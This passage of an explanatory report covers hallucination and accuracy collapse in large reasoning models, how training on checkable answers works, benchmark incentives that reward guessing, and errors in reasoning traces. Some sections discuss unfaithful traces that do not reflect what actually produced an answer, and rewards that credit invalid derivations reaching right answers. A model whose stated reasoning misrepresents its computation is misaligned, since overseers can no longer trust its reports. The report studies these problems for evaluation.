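# Hallucination and collapse in large reasoning models, and whether external protocols reduce them

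## What are large reasoning models, and what do hallucination, collapse and external protocol mean?

A large reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to generate many intermediate steps before it answers. The first prominent one was o1, which OpenAI released in an early version on 12 September 2024. By early 2026 these models were mainstream. They do especially well in mathematics, programming and science, but they also invent facts and steps, their accuracy can drop abruptly as a problem grows, and they lose track of what they are doing in long tasks. Developers respond by adding procedures around the model that look up documents, run code, compare several attempts or have a second model review the work. These procedures may reduce errors, or they may hide the fact that the model is still unreliable. Telling the two apart requires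 clear definitions, because researchers use several of the key terms in more than one sense.

### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper, accordingly defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

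P(t₁, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

When the model correctly names a prize winner, it does so because training made that name probable at that point. No step in this loop looks up a fact. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Each token, right or wrong, then becomes part of the input for all later tokens.

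The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the model on a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numerical weights when its predictions are wrong. In post-training, they refine the resulting base model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For chat assistants, the reward has typically come from human preferences. People compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer.

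### Training on checkable answers

A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" can get an ordinary language model to write out intermediate steps. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, does not change the model, whereas reasoning models came from a change in training.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the models o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Reinforcement learning that uses such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an improvement on human feedback because it needs no human raters, though this advantage is limited to tasks that can be checked automatically.

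OpenAI described its training only in outline. DeepSeek published the details of its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also covers a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each training question, this first version generated 16 attempts, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. DeepSeek used a fixed rule to compare final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions, and a compiler to help run programs against test cases. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for the correct format. The algorithm then scored each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

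Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and count 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, none differs from the mean, so the question provides no training signal.

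Over many such rounds, the attempts grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach, although DeepSeek had supplied no worked examples of this behaviour at that stage. The reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so an attempt that reached the right number through an invalid step received the same reward as a sound derivation. DeepSeek trained the fuller version, DeepSeek-R1, in further stages that used readable examples and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, partly because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

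### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text of a model's intermediate steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and gives a strained justification for each line. A reasoning model goes through the lines, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares how well each fits, and settles on coffee beans.

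A provider may show users the full trace, a summary of it or nothing. For o1, OpenAI withheld the raw trace and showed a model-written summary instead, as it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Outsiders cannot check for errors in steps that the summary leaves out. Even a full trace is generated text and not necessarily a transcript of the model's hidden computation, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports.

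Yu and colleagues use the term "large reasoning model" more broadly, to include systems that also search among samples or use tools. The narrower sense, which covers only the trained model, is useful because it separates the model from the procedures around it, so we can ask whether a correct answer is due to the model or to those procedures.

### Hallucination and the three meanings of support

The word hallucination entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how it spread from there in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Summarisation researchers used it for statements the document did not support, even true ones. When models began answering questions without a document, it came to mean fluent but factually wrong statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models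 Hallucinate*, use it for plausible falsehoods, a type of error they attribute partly to tests that reward guessing.

The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of these usages but not another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has received a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what counts as true, what information the model could see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

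A slightly wider definition, close to that of Yu and colleagues, is more useful for reasoning models. It defines hallucination as generated content that lacks support under the task's own standard, such as the facts, a supplied document or the rules of a puzzle. Another of Liu and colleagues' examples shows the difference. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, and according to the retrieved document it has no real capital. The model names a capital anyway and adds a population of two million. Liu and colleagues classify the capital as false and the population as unknown. Under the wider definition, the population is also a hallucination if the task requires support from the document, because the document doesn't give one. In an open search, though, failing to find a source does not establish that a claim is false.

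"Support" itself covers three separate questions.

**Factuality** is researchers' term for whether a claim is true. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of the actual winner, Jon Fosse.

**Source faithfulness** means that the supplied source supports the model's output. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an unfaithful summary, which says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the source article says the agency approved it in 2019.

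**Process faithfulness** means that the displayed reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. Yet when a user asks how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Claude's answer that 36 and 59 sum to 95 is true, even though its explanation does not match the computation. Similarly, a true statement from outside a designated document passes the factuality test but not the source faithfulness test.

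Process faithfulness is the hardest of the three to test, because the evaluator has to find out what caused the answer. The arithmetic example concerns an explanation given after the answer, but a trace written before the answer raises the same problem. In one common test, researchers plant a hint in the question, confirm that it changed the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares this test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The test does measure whether the trace discloses a known influence, but whether an omission makes the rest of the trace unfaithful depends on how complete one expects an explanation to be.

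Within a trace, the unit of hallucination is the fabricated step, meaning a premise, inference, action or result that has no basis. None of these terms implies an intention to mislead. Yu and colleagues stress that deception requires evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation, which a false statement alone does not provide.

### Accuracy collapse and loss of coherence

Accuracy collapse is a fall in accuracy to near zero once problems pass a certain size or depth. Hallucination is a property of particular claims, but a single answer can't reveal a collapse, so researchers have to pose the same kind of problem at increasing sizes and plot the results. Accuracy can collapse even if the model invents nothing, since a model that stops halfway through a long solution also scores zero.

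On a long task, a model may be able to do every part and still repeat finished work, contradict an earlier decision or drift away from the goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, described this in AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. As tasks grew longer, agents often lost track of their progress, and even a pop-up advertisement on a website could disrupt a task.

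Researchers use a few measures to separate the possible causes of these failures. Step accuracy is the probability that a model completes a step correctly. Horizon length is the number of steps it can complete without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Self-conditioning is the tendency to make more errors when the model's context (the text it is working from) already contains its own errors. Hallucination can therefore contribute to collapse, because a result fabricated early in a task can make later steps worse.

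"Collapse" here means accuracy collapse, a trained model's loss of accuracy on harder problems. It is unrelated to "model collapse", the degradation of models trained on the output of other models.

### External protocols

An external protocol is a fixed procedure around a model that supplies information, runs computations, divides the work, checks it or decides whether to release it. The checker is whatever accepts or rejects an output. Yu and colleagues identify weaknesses in every main kind:

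| What does the checking | Typical procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The model reviews its own answer | The review can repeat the false premise behind the answer |
| Another model (a "model judge") | A second model grades the answer or its steps | Models with similar training can share mistakes |
| A source | Software or a model compares each claim with a document or database | A poor search can miss evidence or introduce errors |
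| A program or proof checker | A computer runs tests on code or verifies a formal proof | Tests cover only some requirements, and a proof may concern an altered version of the problem |
| Repeated samples | The model answers many times and the commonest answer wins | All the samples can contain the same error |
| A person | An expert reviews the answer and the evidence | Review is slow and costly, and depends on how the evidence is presented |

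The same check can serve different purposes. OpenAI used voting among 64 samples to choose an answer from o1, whereas *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) studies a model's assessment of its own answer as a signal for when to withhold it. Protocols also combine checks. For example, a protocol that splits a task into small steps might use voting at each step and a program to check the final result.

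What a checker can do depends on what it can access. Yu and colleagues describe a reasoning trace for finding the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The trace gives the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, makes similar mistakes with the other factors, and arrives at 27, when the correct answer is 3. A program can reject 27 by redoing the calculation, without seeing the trace, but it needs the trace to find the first wrong step and therefore where to restart.

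Several of these checkers are also used in training. A compiler that runs test cases can supply the reward for training a reasoning model, which changes the model itself. The same compiler can also screen the finished model's programs before a user receives them, without changing the model.

### Coverage, selective risk and underlying error rate

Describing a system that may decline to answer takes at least two numbers, coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers instead of declining or passing to someone else. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it releases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines both for image classifiers, pairing a classifier with a selection function that either accepts each prediction or replaces it with "don't know". The selection function typically compares a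 confidence score with a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks answers well, lowers selective risk too. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to language models and shows why the denominator matters. Some studies report wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined to answer. A system can lower that share by withholding answers at random. Selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong, so random withholding does not lower it on average.

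The underlying error rate is the error rate of the model's outputs before any external check filters or repairs them. It can stay the same while selective risk falls, because the checker has withheld more of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues note that, at a fixed coverage, selective risk can fall only if the system generates fewer wrong answers or gets better at withholding wrong answers rather than right ones. An evaluator who sees only the released answers cannot tell which has happened. Measuring the underlying rate means scoring the withheld outputs as well, and scoring repaired outputs as they were before the repair. It also means stating what information the model was given, since a model that receives a relevant document before answering may make fewer errors.

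## Do reasoning models get more facts wrong than models that answer directly?

Some reasoning models get more facts wrong than comparable models that answer directly, while others get fewer wrong. Much depends on how developers trained the model and how often it attempts an answer instead of declining. It is harder to tell whether reasoning itself adds factual errors, because reasoning models usually differ in several other ways from the models they are compared with.

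### The PersonQA results of 2025

Concern grew in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. One test, PersonQA, consists of questions on publicly available facts about people. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, doubted that this result deserved the dozens of headlines it received, because OpenAI had apparently published no further details of the test.

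All three models reason before they answer, so the figures cannot show how reasoning models compare with direct-answering ones. They do show what happens when a model answers more often. o3 also gave more right answers than o1, and OpenAI explained that it made more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. The system card has no formula for the hallucination rate. However, o3's right and wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, add up to 100%, which suggests that both figures are shares of all questions. If so, the rest of the table follows by arithmetic:

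| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 answered about 29 more than o1, 12 of them correctly and 17 incorrectly. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was 36%, compared with 25% for o1, so it was higher but had not doubled. The two models performed nearly the same on SimpleQA. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge, but it had no firm explanation for the gap between o1 and o3.

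### Twelve pairs of models

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 pairs of models. Each pair matched a reasoning model with a related model that answers directly, where possible the one it was trained from. Working from memory alone, the models answered 4,326 questions from SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA. The model Qwen3-32B graded the answers.

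The pairs covered three training recipes. In the full recipe, developers first train a model on examples of long reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some developers use reinforcement learning alone, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Others use distillation alone, which means training a model on the reasoning traces of a stronger one. The table shows the range of accuracy changes, in percentage points, from the direct-answering model to the reasoning model.

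| Training recipe | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Distillation alone | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both tests. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Average accuracy across the two tests fell for each of the other eight models. The largest drop was on TriviaQA, where MiMo-7B-RL-Zero scored 15.5%, compared with 45.4% for its base model.

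Yao and colleagues conclude that the full training recipe tends to reduce hallucination and the shorter ones tend to increase it. But they measured accuracy, which also falls when a model gets stuck in a loop and never answers. They observed such loops more often in the models trained with reinforcement learning alone, so part of those models' drop in accuracy may come from unanswered questions rather than false statements.

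The pairs also don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Training data, rewards and optimisation methods changed together, and the training recipes came from different developers working with models of different sizes. Some pairs were also imperfectly matched. DeepSeek-R1 was compared with the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 because running the base model would have cost too much. The closest to a controlled comparison comes from Qwen3-32B, which can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. Turning it on raised accuracy from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA and from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA.

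Answer length also matters. Yu and colleagues cite a study of long answers in which DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than the models it was compared with. A long answer contains more claims that can be wrong, so R1 can look better than related models on short questions but worse on essays.

### A stricter test of the trade-off

To show that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual accuracy, an experiment has to find both effects and trace them to the same cause. Yu and colleagues turn this into a formal criterion, the "matched joint adverse-effect test". Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability that an intervention produces, and ΔF the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better on both. The intervention has a joint adverse effect if

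ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and loss that researchers consider meaningful. They must choose these margins before the evaluation. Suppose both margins are 3 points. A change in training that raises a mathematics score from 60 to 70 and lowers a factual score from 50 to 45 meets the criterion. If the factual score falls only to 49, it does not. The statistical uncertainty must also be small enough to rule out changes inside the margins.

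The experiment must also isolate the intervention. If researchers vary how long a finished model reasons, they have to keep its weights and all other settings the same. If they vary the training, they have to start every version from the same base model and control the other training choices. They must also measure reasoning ability separately, because neither a longer trace nor the label "reasoning model" shows that a model reasons better.

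Yu and colleagues applied the criterion to 58 sources, and none met it, even when they dropped the requirements for preset margins and for reporting uncertainty. The comparison by Yao and colleagues fails the criterion because data, rewards and optimisation varied together and it had no separate threshold for reasoning ability. Another study kept the model fixed and found that more computation improved its recall of facts, although answers were less accurate when the reasoning trace contained a wrong fact. The researchers did not insert these wrong facts, so difficult questions could have caused both the wrong facts and the wrong answers.

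This leaves the trade-off unresolved. Yu and colleagues stress that no study qualified because of how researchers have designed and reported their experiments, and that this absence does not show that reasoning is harmless.

### When an instruction conflicts with what the model has learned

An experiment on bibliographies comes closer to this standard because it varies the reasoning setting within the same model. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known, peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Niimi chose topics where the important papers mostly appear at conferences, which made the instruction hard to follow. The models had no search tools and had to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, so they could not reply "I don't know". Niimi ran both models with reasoning on, and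 again with reasoning off for GPT-5.2 and at its minimum for Gemini. Twenty students looked up the records in Google Scholar.

With little or no reasoning, the models often broke the rule by listing real conference papers or preprints. With reasoning, they broke it much less often, but they more often changed the citation details of real papers to make them look like journal articles. GPT-5.2 and Gemini each made such changes about 6 percentage points more often with reasoning. In one case, a reasoning model attributed Autoformer, a NeurIPS paper, to an IEEE journal and made up the volume, issue and page numbers.

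| Share of 250 records | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Paper does not exist | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Niimi reports two different rates of nonexistent papers for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 8.8% in one place and 20 out of 250 records (8.0%) in another. The table uses 8.0%. The rise in nonexistent papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

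Niimi thinks the models replaced honest rule-breaking with distortions that are harder to detect. Altered records are hard to spot because a reader who searches for the title will find a real paper. But most of the fall in rule-breaking was not offset by more distortion or fabrication. The share of records with none of the three kinds of error (100% minus their combined rates) rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini, though some of these records still had smaller mistakes.

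Niimi also scored whether each paper existed and had accurate details, regardless of the journal rule. With reasoning, the number of fully accurate records rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. Gemini followed the journal rule better but gave fewer fully accurate records, which resembles the effect Yu and colleagues were looking for. However, following a journal rule is not a separate measure of reasoning ability, and the study did not allow models to decline. A model allowed to return four good articles and leave six places empty might have behaved differently.

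### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two parts, one for each stage of training. In pre-training, they argue, a model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones when half the examples are valid and half are random errors. A model's own probabilities can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

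error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the training text around the threshold, and it is normally small after pre-training. The middle term is also small when there are many possible wrong answers. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

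This does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a poor model of its training text. Developers could use post-training to teach a model to decline to answer. According to the second part of the explanation, this has not worked better because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

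Suppose a model's best guess is right one time in ten. With no penalty for errors, guessing earns an average of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points

while declining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing earns

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 points

and declining is better. On a whole test, the effect can reverse a ranking. Imagine two models that can each answer 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. Without a penalty, the guesser wins by 64 points to 60, despite 36 false answers. With a one-point penalty, it loses by 28 to 60.

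Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer.

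These incentives also apply to models that answer directly, so they are not by themselves a reason to expect reasoning models to do worse. Reasoning models might do worse if reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of guessing. A reward for correct final answers works like a test with no penalty for wrong answers, since a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing. Yu and colleagues find some support for this idea but no decisive experiment. To test it decisively, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with different rewards, keep everything else the same, and count both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

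Reasoning can also remove some errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its trace and correctly counted one. Spelling out the word helps because the question already contains the information needed to answer it, but similar reasoning can't produce a person's birthday if the model never learned it.

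### Objections to the guessing account

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and reworded them without adding hints. They also varied the instructions and the randomness of the output. They called the original error a "semantic illusion" if any version produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version produced a confident wrong answer. A semantic illusion suggests that the model had the information but failed to use it, rather than guessing about something it didn't know.

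But a lucky guess could also pass this test. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly on each of 30 rewordings would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, if the guesses were independent. For the median question in the semantic illusion group, the Gemma and Llama models that Kim and colleagues studied were right on only 17% and 13% of the rewordings, so some of these cases may be guesses.

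A more theoretical objection concerns the meaning of "fact". *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, whose main result the newer paper recovers, has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. If a model trained on Wikipedia produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, the framework would count it as a hallucination. The newer paper separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that realistic text would only lead to more errors, so this assumption barely weakens their conclusion.

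They acknowledge other limits. Their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") ignore how serious an error is and miss other ways a model can express uncertainty, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question.

### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* that deducts points for wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main score runs from −100 to 100. Declining to answer is not penalized, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right lowers the expected score. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

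Scores have since risen a great deal. In the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Easier questions don't explain the rise, because the October 2026 update removed questions that models had largely mastered, which lowered most scores. There is also little sign that models had memorised the published questions, since 86 models did almost equally well on the private ones.

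The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. This does not mean that 4% of their answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much this matters. Its accuracy of 79% and score of 67 imply that about 12% of all its responses are wrong. The other 9% are partial answers or refusals, so its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Compare it with an imaginary model that knows little and declines nearly everything else:

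| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 10% |
| Wrong | 12% | 7% |
| Partial or not attempted | 9% | 83% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 41% |

The cautious model has a far lower hallucination rate, but its answers are about three times as likely to be wrong. Something similar may explain why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, at 8%. The Gemini results, however, show that developers can train a strong model to decline most questions it would otherwise get wrong, even though many other tests reward guessing.

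Artificial Analysis also ran Claude Fable 5.2 on the benchmark at several effort settings, which control how much it reasons. Between the "high" and "max" settings, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, while the share of wrong answers stayed at about 12% to 13%. The comparison doesn't include the same model with reasoning switched off, so it can't show whether the model gets more facts wrong when it reasons than when it answers directly.

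### How long such findings last

Most of the experiments on particular models described here used systems that developers have since replaced. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford checked how well older results hold up by retesting 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

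By that standard, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. One of the expired findings concerned invented citations. In a 2023 study, 55% of the citations ChatGPT produced for short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, but some other models still invented them. Hallucination in niche subjects and the invention of software package names had only weakened.

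Queen and Zou chose findings that had attracted attention, and striking early results may fade faster than ordinary ones. An expired finding can still be true of individual models, because the verdict depends on the overall trend. The original prompts also matter, since a model that no longer invents citations in a short literature review might still do so under an instruction as restrictive as Niimi's.

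Invented citations also remain common in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones. According to Yin, preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. The estimate shows how many errors can accumulate when many authors use these systems. It does not contradict the Stanford result, because the papers predate the newest models.

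## How do invented steps and invented actions enter a model's reasoning?

An invented step can enter a reasoning trace as an unsupported premise, a conclusion that does not follow, or a result built on an earlier mistake. Models that use tools can also invent actions, for example by calling a tool that does not exist or reporting work they never did. These errors may look the same in the final answer, but they need different fixes.

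### Four kinds of error and how to repair them

Yu and colleagues classify errors in a trace by where the repair has to start. Suppose a model is estimating how many dentists a city needs:

| Error | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported premise | The model uses a population figure that no source gives | Find the correct figure |
| Invalid inference | The figure is right, but the model divides it wrongly | Redo the division |
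| Reuse of an earlier error | The model bases a budget on the wrong number of dentists | Redo every step that depends on that number |
| Answer that contradicts the trace | The trace arrives at 300 dentists, but the model answers 200 | Compare the answer with the trace, and check both |

The remainder problem from the first section, dividing 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 by 33, shows how these errors combine. The correct method replaces each factor with its own remainder. Since 31 × 33 = 1023, the remainders are 1, 24, 27 and 30, and

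1 × 24 × 27 × 30 = 19,440 = 589 × 33 + 3

so the answer is 3. The model's first mistake, taking the remainder of 1024 as 29, is an invalid inference, because the question supplies the right number and the model miscalculates. The model then reuses this value and three other wrong remainders in its multiplication, which leads to 27.

The model's answer is also 27, so a checker that only compares the answer with the trace would find nothing wrong, even though the reasoning is incorrect. Even one early mistake can produce a wrong answer that matches the trace. If 29 had been the only error, correct multiplication from there would have given 21, which is still wrong. In the real trace, correcting 29 to 1 would not be enough, because the product would still include three other wrong remainders.

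Another of Yu and colleagues' cases contains a contradiction. The task is to decide which statements are enough to identify a number. The model correctly derives 43 from statement I combined with either II or III, but then wrongly treats II and III as sufficient together, although both mean only that the digits differ by one. It picks an option that conflicts with its valid results. Both traces come from a dataset in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), for which experts annotated the output of four language models. They illustrate the categories but do not show how often reasoning models make each error.

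People can apply these categories fairly consistently. Two members of Yu and colleagues' laboratory independently labelled 48 traces, and in 41 of them they agreed on where the first error was or that there was none. They agreed most about whether the answer matched the trace and least about unsupported premises. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label the steps in traces from 10 models, then used software to group the errors. This produced a similar division, between faulty deductions and claims that the source did not support. Some steps departed from the source even though the final answer was correct.

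Long traces are harder to diagnose because they include approaches that the reasoning model tries and abandons. A mistake in an abandoned branch does no harm unless a later step uses it. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes an attempt to use a strong language model to find the errors in such traces. The method failed on traces longer than 10,000 tokens, where the strong model often attributed the error to an abandoned branch instead of the final derivation.

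### Premises that the model adds

Some of the best evidence on invented premises comes from graph colouring puzzles, in which a model has to colour a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested reasoning models from five developers on these puzzles. The prompt listed every connection, so the models did not have to recall any facts. Another version replaced the points with people who did not want to wear the same colour shirt as a friend.

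Suppose Alice is friends with Bob, Bob is friends with Carol, and friends must wear different shirt colours, with only red and green available. Alice and Carol can wear red while Bob wears green. If a model adds a friendship between Alice and Carol, it can correctly deduce from its altered version of the problem that no arrangement works. The deduction is sound, so the way to fix the error is to check the list of friendships.

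In the main test, Heyman and Zylberberg posed 500 puzzles with eight points and four colours, each five times in both versions. The most common error for nearly all the models was to call a solvable puzzle impossible. Where they could, the researchers searched the traces or explanations for connections that were not in the prompt, then checked whether those connections would have made the puzzle impossible. They would have done so for 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 wrong "impossible" answers on the mathematical version, and for 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 16 on the shirt version. For Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, the figure was only 17 of 143, so that model must often have failed for other reasons.

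An invented connection in a trace might not have caused the wrong answer. The models most often invented a connection between the last two points, numbered 6 and 7, so the researchers tested this by generating solvable puzzles that would become impossible if that connection existed. Almost every model made more errors on these than on other solvable puzzles with the same range of connections. This is stronger evidence of cause because it relies only on the final answers. Adding puzzles built around a connection that models rarely invent would have made the test stricter.

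In mathematical proofs, a model can pass off an unsupported premise as background knowledge, an error known as premise smuggling. It writes that a claim follows from a "standard argument" or a "fundamental result" when that claim is the part that needs proving. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this at least once in each of eight proofs it wrote for three research-level questions, although none of the proofs contained a confirmed invented citation. Checking citations does not catch premise smuggling, because the model cites nothing for the claim.

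A model can state a false premise even when it can produce the correct fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 2,500 problems. When a small model answered wrongly, a much larger model located the hallucinated step. If that step contained a false fact, the larger model turned the fact into a separate question and asked the small model that question in isolation. The small model answered correctly in nearly 70% of the cases with hallucinations. Hu and colleagues conclude that it had the correct fact and that the surrounding reasoning caused the error.

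That figure may overstate the effect of context. The model could have answered the separate question correctly by luck, and it might also have got the fact right if it had generated the same step again. The result still matters for repair, because if the model can often supply a missing fact when asked separately, looking it up is not the only remedy.

### Why errors survive rechecking

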